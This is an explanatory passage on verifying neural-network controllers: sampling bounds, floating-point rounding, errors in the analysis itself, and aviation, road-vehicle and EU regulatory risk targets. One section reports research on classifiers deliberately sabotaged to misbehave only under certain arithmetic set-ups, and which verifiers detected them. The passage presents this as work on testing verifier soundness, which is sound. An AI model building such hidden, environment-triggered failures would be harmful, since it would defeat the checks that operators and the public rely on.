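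μ(V) ≤ μ(W) × 3/n

If μ(W) is one in a million, 3,000 draws are enough for a limit of one in a billion. When branch and bound has found no unsafe boxes, W could consist of its undecided boxes and any part of the distribution it did not analyse.

In a closed loop, a rare violation may depend on the disturbance at every step as well as on the starting state. Scher, Sadraddini and colleagues therefore sample whole sequences of sensor errors and other disturbances to estimate the probability that a robot breaks its specification within a fixed number of steps (*Ensuring Reliable Robot Task Performance through Probabilistic Rare-Event Verification and Synthesis*, 2023). The method can treat the robot as a black box, so it can be used with neural-network controllers. It also generates new failing runs for engineers to study. But the user must know the probability distribution of the disturbances,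 and this distribution can't depend on the robot's state. Scher and colleagues also bound the estimate's error for linear systems, but a loop containing a neural network is usually nonlinear.

### When the proof is about a different network

Sound bounds avoid the uncertainty of sampling, but most of them apply to an ideal network that calculates with exact real numbers. The computer in a car rounds its results, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ evaluated from left to right gives 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Computers that split a sum between parallel processors may not use the same order every time.

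Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity showed in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) that this difference can defeat verifiers whose proofs are valid for the ideal network. They altered an image classifier so that it worked normally on some computer set-ups and misclassified almost every image on others. One version running on a graphics processor classified 98.11% of images correctly when it handled ten at a time, but only 0.11% one at a time. They then gave the altered networks to eight well-known verifiers.

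| What triggers the bad behaviour | Verifiers that detected it |
|---|---|
| Number format (32-bit or 64-bit) | None |
| Order of addition, easy case | All eight |
| Order of addition, harder case | DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono |
| Order of addition, hardest case | None |

The other four verifiers were MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN. Szász and colleagues attribute the successes in the harder case to luck, because nothing in those tools guarantees success. The hardest case is also the least realistic. Some orders of addition would trigger its bad behaviour, but none of the set-ups they tried did.

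Because these networks were sabotaged, the experiment shows that a valid proof can fail in practice, but not how often it does. In an ordinary network, rounding errors are usually tiny and matter only where the output is very close to the limit. An engineer can allow for them by proving the property with a margin larger than the largest possible rounding error. Szász and colleagues also suggest fixing the order and precision of every operation in the deployed system and having the verifier follow them exactly. That should be easier on a dedicated chip in a car than on a shared graphics processor.

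Another approach is to verify the program code itself, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of an error this can catch. Some networks use the function x / (|x| + 1) because it takes less computation than the S-shaped sigmoid functions. In exact arithmetic, this function never decreases as x grows, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at about x = 15.000003.

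Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on 912 small programs, ranging from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the correct answer for 11% of the programs, a wrong one for 3%, and no verdict on the rest, so about a fifth of their answers were wrong. The tools could not reliably handle more than one layer of a network at a time. For now, an engineer has to choose between a good proof about an ideal network and an unreliable check of the real one, although most of the tools improved considerably after an earlier version of the test appeared.

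### The chance that the analysis is wrong

Rounding is only one way a proof can go wrong. Littlewood and Strigini point out that people and proof software make mistakes, and that even a correct proof applies only to a description of the product and its surroundings. If we learned that a proof was wrong, the true failure rate could be anywhere from very low to very high.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to include this possibility in the probability itself. Let X be the event that the controller violates its property, and let A mean that the analysis is right. Then

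P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

A verification tool supplies only P(X given A). Suppose this is one in a billion, the analysis has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being wrong, and the controller violates its property once in 1,000 starts if it is wrong. The total is

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

or one in a million, a thousand times the computed figure. The next table keeps the violation probability at one in 1,000 if the analysis is wrong, and varies the other two numbers.

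| Computed probability | Chance that the analysis is wrong | Violations per billion starts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1,001 |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 100,000 | 11 |

If most of the risk comes from possible errors in the analysis, making the analysis a hundred times less likely to be wrong removes about 99% of the risk, while making the computed probability a thousand times smaller removes almost none of it.

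An error rate of 1 in 1,000 may well be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. None of these figures describes neural network verification. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody collects evidence of how often a "proved" property turns out to be false, so any value for P(not A) is largely a judgement.

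Ord and colleagues divide the possible errors into those in the theory, the model and the calculation. For a braking controller, the theory is the physics of motion. The model includes the equations for this particular car and the operating distribution, which may be wrong because traffic is hard to predict. The calculation includes the verifier's code and its rounding. The model is probably the weakest of the three, because the physics is well established and other people can rerun the calculation.

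Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, an error in the analysis could just as easily mean that the true probability is lower than the computed one as that it is higher. But when the computed figure is one in a billion, the true probability could be much higher and can be only very slightly lower.

A second analysis can help if its errors are independent of the first's. If each analysis has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is one in a million, and the total in the example falls to about two in a billion. Independence is hard to achieve, because two verifiers that use the same model of the car will both be wrong if the model is wrong. Comparing their results can still reveal calculation errors, as the unexplained gap between StarV and random sampling on an ACAS Xu network shows.

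Real tests can also reduce the risk from a flawed analysis, and this doesn't require billions of them. Suppose the analysis is wrong and the true violation probability is x. The chance that the controller passes n trials and then fails the next one is x(1 − x)ⁿ, which never exceeds about 0.37/n, whatever x is. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the analysis is wrong, and a million trials produce no violation, the possible flaw adds at most about 0.37 in a billion to the violation probability, bringing the total to about 1.4 in a billion. Without any analysis, the same million trials would support a limit of only three in a million.

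This combination is the best argument for computing very small probabilities, but it depends on the guess of 1 in 1,000. Simulated trials can't replace real ones if they rely on the same model as the proof. Ten thousand cars that each start once a day would complete a million real trials in 100 days, but people on the road would be exposed to the risk during that time. Salako and Muhammad describe earlier work on deploying automated cars in stages, which limits that risk while there is still little evidence.

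### What a small figure can still do

An engineer who doubts that a controller fails exactly once in a billion starts can still use the figure to compare controllers. Suppose a second controller, analysed with the same model and distribution, has a computed failure probability of one in 10,000. Even if errors in the analysis could add one in a million to both figures, the first controller is clearly better. With errors of that size, the analysis couldn't distinguish one in a billion from one in a trillion. A comparison can also fail if an error affects the two controllers differently, for example if real traffic often produces the gaps at which only one of them fails.

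The location of V is more trustworthy than its probability. If a tool reports that a network fails at 90.04 metres, an engineer can check by running the deployed software on that input. The check doesn't depend on the distribution of gaps or on the verifier's arithmetic, and the location is almost all an engineer needs to start on a repair or a guard.

The calculation also helps decide what to test. Nearly all trials drawn from ordinary driving would fall in states where the verifier has already proved the network safe. So it makes more sense to run the real hardware close to the edges of V and in the boxes that the verifier left undecided, and test the car where its model is least certain, such as on wet roads or with worn brakes. Once the computed probability is far below the plausible error in the model, a week of measuring how the real brakes respond is more useful than another week of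 branch and bound.

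## How small is small enough under safety standards and law

An engineer with a reliable estimate of the violation probability still needs a limit to compare it with. Aviation regulators publish safety targets, which cap how often a given harm may occur, usually per hour of operation. Road-vehicle standards and European AI law leave more of the choice of limit to the manufacturer.

### Aviation's targets

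The main rule on system failures in large aircraft is numbered 25.1309 in both American and European regulations, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) brought its text close to the European one in 2024. The rule applies to failure conditions, which are effects on the aircraft and the people in it, such as a loss of control, whatever combination of failures causes them. It describes probability only in words, such as "extremely improbable", and the regulators' advisory documents give approximate numbers for those words.

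| Severity | Typical effect | Required likelihood | Highest average rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | Remote | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 1 in a billion |

The figure of one in a billion comes from old accident records and a round number. Large aircraft once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these. Regulators assumed that an aircraft might have about a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

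10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The target therefore applies to each failure condition and covers all its causes. If a network, a sensor and a power supply can each cause the same collision, their combined contribution must stay within one in a billion.

Rule 25.1309 also forbids any catastrophic failure condition that results from a single failure, however improbable that failure is. Engineers apply this mainly to components that break. But a design with no safeguard to stop one bad action by a network from causing a crash would conflict with the purpose of the rule, even if the probability of a violation were tiny.

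### From encounters to flight hours

Verification tools usually give a probability per input or per encounter, so an engineer has to convert it:

rate of harm per hour = violation probability × encounters per hour × probability of harm given a violation

For ACAS Xu network 1-6 and property P2, StarV's exact calculation gave a violation probability of 0.00000907. The other two rates here are invented. Suppose that an aircraft has 0.01 encounters per flight hour, or one every 100 hours, and that one violation in ten ends in a collision. The collision rate is then

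0.00000907 × 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 9 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

This is nine times the target for a catastrophic failure condition. The result changes completely with the other available figures for the same network.

| Source of the violation probability | Per encounter | Collisions per flight hour | Multiple of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0.0000004 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.4 |
| StarV, exact | 0.00000907 | 9 × 10⁻⁹ | 9 |
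| StarV, counting the unexamined remainder | 0.0134 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 13,400 |

At these rates, the target allows a violation probability of one in a million per encounter, so whether the network met it would depend on how the unexplained disagreement between sampling and StarV was resolved. Extending StarV's analysis to five standard deviations would not prove compliance, because the inputs outside that range would have a combined probability about three times what the target allows.

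None of these figures estimates a real collision rate, because violations of P2 turned out to be acceptable and the assumed distribution did not come from flight records. Also, ACAS Xu is for unmanned aircraft, which 25.1309 does not directly cover.

The result also depends on which event the engineer counts. Bad advisories occur ten times as often as collisions in this example, or about 9 × 10⁻⁸ times per flight hour. If the engineer classed a bad advisory as hazardous, the limit would be 10⁻⁷ and the network would narrowly pass. That classification would be hard to defend because one bad advisory in ten ends in a collision, but the engineer couldn't see this problem from the violation probability alone.

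### Why software has no failure rate

Safety analysts applying Rule 25.1309 usually assume that only hardware fails at random, according to Issue 02 of the machine learning concept paper published by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in March 2024. They include the reliability of the computer and its input data in their calculations, but they do not calculate a failure rate for the software.

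Developers of airborne software must match the rigour of their work to the worst effect an error could have. Software whose errors could contribute to a catastrophe gets development assurance level A, and the levels run down to E for software with no effect on safety. The standard DO-178C sets 71 objectives for level A and 26 for level D. Developers must, for example, trace the code back to written requirements and measure how much of the code their tests exercise.

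Meeting the objectives for level A doesn't show that software fails less than once in a billion hours. Regulators rely on rigour partly because testing can't confirm a rate that low. They also expect the design of the whole system to limit the damage if an error remains, for example by keeping one mistake from disabling every backup.

Parts of this process don't work for a neural network. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out that engineers cannot trace individual weights to requirements. Measuring test coverage is also of little use, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. The three work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, which would have to supply the missing evidence.

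### Two ways to treat the violating region

Under conventional practice, the violating region V would be a design error, and the developer could not count the probability of a violation alongside hardware failure rates. The developer would have to correct the error or show that it doesn't matter.

This treatment could still allow the controller into service, because conventional software can enter service with open problem reports, which record known faults that the developer has not fixed. The developer has to argue that each fault is tolerable, and the small size of V could be part of that argument.

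The alternative is to treat V as a source of failures with a measurable rate. The network is fixed, but the encounters vary, so nobody can predict which flight will enter V. Engineers can rarely measure what share of inputs would trigger a hidden fault in ordinary software, but a verifier can bound that share for a small network. This weakens one practical reason for refusing to give software a failure rate, although engineers still need the operating distribution to calculate one.

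A more basic limitation is that the violation probability for P2 covers only violations of P2. The network may also behave badly in ways that no written property forbids, and rigorous development is meant to reduce those errors too. An engineer can therefore use the probability to judge a known V, but not to replace the rest of the evidence.

Both treatments appear in *ARP6983 / ED-324*, a draft standard for machine learning in aviation. A slide in the committee's presentation to the FAA (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025) describes a deployed model as software that is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. The same slide equates safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds and the acceptance of some error.

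The two statements are compatible if the requirement itself allows some error. A network with a small V is incorrect if the requirement is "never rate clear of conflict worst", but may be correct if the requirement is "do so in at most one encounter in a million". The choice of requirement is therefore important, and the developer has to make it before measuring V, because otherwise they could set the limit to fit the result.

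### What EASA asks of a network

EASA's Issue 02 relies on both numerical failure estimates and rigorous development. Its general test is that using AI should create no more risk than using an equivalent traditional system. EASA also expects developers to define performance measures for the network that give a cautious estimate of how often each type of failure will occur.

One suggested approach starts with the error rate on the available data, called the in-sample error, and adds a margin for inputs that the data don't contain:

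out-of-sample error ≤ in-sample error + generalisation margin

The developer converts this limit into a probability for each type of failure and then allows for any later processing that catches bad outputs. The margin can easily make up most of the result. With a million independent test examples, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, gives a margin of about 0.0012 at 95% confidence. That is about 1,200 times the whole allowance in the collision example, which was one in a million. Even if none of the examples produced an error, the 3/n rule would give a limit of about three in a million, which is still too high.

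EASA warns that these error rates are averages. It therefore suggests that developers also look for parts of the operating conditions where errors are unusually large, then limit the network's use there, change the system or find another remedy. A developer who knew where V was but reported only its average probability would have skipped this step. On this point, EASA's guidance is closest to the view that engineers should repair or guard V before judging the remaining risk.

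EASA's guidance also offers a way to deal with the unexamined inputs, since it expects a system to detect inputs outside the conditions its network was designed for and to stay safe when they occur. For a network with a few numerical inputs, such as those of ACAS Xu, this check could be fairly simple. If a monitor caught all but one in 10,000 of the inputs that StarV left out, the undetected remainder would fall from about 0.0134 to 0.0000013. But a backup would have to take over in more than 1% of encounters, so the backup's safety would matter much more.

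Even a very small violation probability doesn't make a network acceptable for every job. Under Issue 02, EASA will at first accept only machine-learning components that contain nothing at level A or B, the levels for software that can contribute to catastrophic or hazardous failures. Its reasons are that it has little operating experience with such components and that nobody yet has an accepted way to show compliance with some of the hardest objectives. It also acknowledges that relating machine-learning probabilities to safety analysis is difficult and needs more research.

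A guard may offer a partial way around the restriction. ARP4754B, the standard for developing aircraft systems, allows some catastrophic functions to combine a part developed to level A with an independent part developed to a lower level. A conventional guard at level A could in principle protect the aircraft from a network at level C. The developer would have to show that the guard prevents the catastrophe on its own. This is harder to show if the guard and the network use the same sensor.

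### Formal methods and later European rules

A proven upper limit on μ(V) would be stronger evidence than a test score, but regulators have not settled how much credit to give it. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA is exploring formal analysis of neural networks as one acceptable way to show compliance. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) reports that no regulatory guidelines yet specify which tools and methods developers should use to meet EASA's objectives. A manufacturer that relied on StarV or branch and bound would therefore probably have to agree with the regulator on what the result proved, including how to treat rounding and undecided boxes.

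EASA then published a formal proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It expects the proposed rules to maintain the current level of safety. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA describes initial limits on how critical AI systems may be and a ban on learning during operation in certified environments. Organisations would also have to define measurable performance indicators and monitor for deviations in service. A developer could use this monitoring to check whether real encounters match the operating distribution used to calculate μ(V).

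EASA still has to connect the proposal's general requirements to the existing rules for aircraft, air traffic control and other areas. Bailey reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* that a second proposal would do this in 2026.

Issue 02 covers systems that assist people or work with them, and it requires that a person be able to intervene in each decision, so it doesn't cover a network that steers an aircraft without supervision. On 3 June 2026, EASA published a proposed Issue 03 that extends the guidance to such systems. EASA (2026) also added reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method used to train the rocket-landing controllers. The consultation closed on 12 August 2026, and the text may still change.

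The draft may also give some weight to the harm a system prevents. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary, describes a proposal to lower the required assurance level by one step if an AI system makes operations safer overall. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures. If the summary is accurate, the expected-harm argument would reduce the evidence a developer must supply, but it would not justify accepting a network that could cause the worst accidents.

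In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) wrote that AI "cannot lower safety expectations". EASA asked authorities to demand evidence in proportion to the risk, including evidence about unusual conditions, but the paper gives no general limit on a network's error rate.

### The FAA and the unfinished standard

The FAA has started with individual projects instead of a general framework. In one, Collins Aerospace used a small neural network to recommend a cruising altitude to pilots. The company and the FAA agreed on how to show that the network met the existing rules. The function was level D and the pilot could ignore the advice, so the case sets little precedent for a network that controls an aircraft.

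The FAA wants to know how the finished network behaves as well as how engineers developed it. Bezzecchi and colleagues list the properties the FAA expects applicants to specify and demonstrate, including the expected error, the statistical confidence in the output and the sensitivity to small changes in the input. A confidence bound on μ(V) would fit this approach well. The FAA has criticised the draft of ARP6983 / ED-324 for concentrating on the development process.

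That standard matters because regulators on both sides of the Atlantic could accept it, as they accept DO-178C for conventional software. Its publication is behind schedule. The first ballot of SAE International's members ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE, the European partner, opened its own consultation that August. The two organizations planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June, but at the end of July 2026 the responsible working group's page on EUROCAE's website, *Artificial Intelligence*, still listed it as a draft with a target date of 30 June.

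The first edition would not cover networks at levels A or B. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes regulators, has not agreed on guidance for those levels. An engineer who proved that a level A network met the one-in-a-billion target would still have no agreed standard for the rest of the evidence. The first edition would also exclude networks that keep learning in service and those trained by reinforcement learning, which the committee has left for a second edition.

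### Road vehicles

Car makers also distinguish hardware failures from design errors. ISO 26262, the main standard for electrical and electronic faults in road vehicles, sets numerical targets for random hardware failures. The strictest target is one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. For software, the standard prescribes development and testing methods instead.

A network that works as trained but brakes too weakly at 90 metres has no fault in this sense. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise because the intended function isn't good enough. It classifies driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Once a verifier has located V, the scenarios in it are known and hazardous. Undecided boxes and the unexamined remainder may contain unknown hazardous scenarios. Manufacturers have to reduce the risk from both groups to an acceptable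 level, so a small V isn't enough to pass a controller if much of the probability remains unexamined.

Under ISO 21448, a manufacturer has to choose and defend its own acceptance criteria, for example by comparison with the accident rate of human drivers. The standard does not set one acceptable rate for all vehicles. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts this framework and ISO 26262 to AI components. It covers wrong outputs from a correctly running model as well as development errors and hardware faults, but it also sets no universal limit on μ(V).

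EU Regulation 2022/1426 gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative criterion for putting fully automated vehicles on the market. Unlike aviation's target, this figure covers all causes together.

Network A, the braking controller with a violation probability of 0.001, can illustrate the conversion. In the earlier example, one violation in 1,000 led to a collision. Suppose also that a car makes two starts an hour and that one collision in 100 kills someone. The rate is then

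0.001 × 2 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 2 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour

This is a fifth of the indicative figure, so network A could meet the criterion if everything else in the vehicle caused no more than the other four fifths. A violation probability a thousand times the one in a million allowed in the aviation example could therefore be tolerable here. This is because a violation is less likely to kill and the target is more lenient, which together outweigh the car's more frequent exposure.

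### Residual risk under the EU AI Act

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to judge that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, is acceptable, but it sets no numerical limit. The provider must also eliminate or reduce the risks it has identified as far as technically feasible through design and development, and address those that remain with controls and warnings. It must test the system against metrics and probability thresholds that it has defined in advance.

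A manufacturer could therefore use a limit on μ(V) as one of its thresholds. But meeting the limit would not be enough if retraining could feasibly remove V, because Article 9 puts improvements in design ahead of controls on the remaining risk. The test applies to each hazard as well as to the total risk, so a manufacturer couldn't excuse a serious risk in one region by pointing to a good average.

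Article 9 doesn't apply directly to aircraft or cars. The Act instead requires EU lawmakers to take its requirements into account when they write rules for these sectors, and EASA responded to that duty for aviation with its 2025 proposal. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law postponed the main duties for high-risk systems in other sectors to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

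### As low as reasonably practicable

British health and safety law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Safety engineers usually call the result "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Court of Appeal explained the test in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when an unsupported roadway collapsed. The person responsible for a risk may leave it in place only if the money, time and trouble needed to avert it would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

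Meeting a numerical target doesn't end this duty. Suppose a collision-avoidance network exactly meets the target of one collision in a billion flight hours, and its fleet flies a million hours a year for 20 years. The expected number of collisions is

20,000,000 × 10⁻⁹ = 0.02

If a collision would kill 100 people, the expected number of deaths is two. Suppose society would spend £2 million to prevent one death, so that removing the risk is worth £4 million. A verified repair that costs £500,000 would then clearly be reasonably practicable, and the manufacturer would have to make it even though the network already meets the target. A £100 million repair would cost 25 times the value of the harm it prevents, and the manufacturer could argue that this is grossly disproportionate. These figures are invented, and the law sets no fixed ratio of cost to benefit.

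Yang and colleagues repaired most of their faulty networks in less than a minute of computing time, but a manufacturer may have to repeat months of tests and analysis on a retrained network. A local patch leaves most of the old evidence valid, so it may be reasonably practicable where retraining isn't. The cost of a repair depends on when the developer looks for V, because fixing a fault before certification costs much less than fixing it in a fleet already in service.

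Under ALARP, the UK Health and Safety Executive also treats some levels of individual risk as unacceptable in all but exceptional circumstances, so a manufacturer can't keep a very dangerous controller merely because the repair is expensive. Where the risk is already very low, the regulator doesn't usually ask for further reductions unless a reasonably practicable improvement is available.

The ALARP duty is to reduce risk, so it doesn't require a remedy that adds more risk than it removes. In the earlier example, a guard raised an already good controller's failures from one to about ten per million starts. ALARP would not require that guard even if it were free, but it would still require a cheap, verified repair that removed V without causing new violations.
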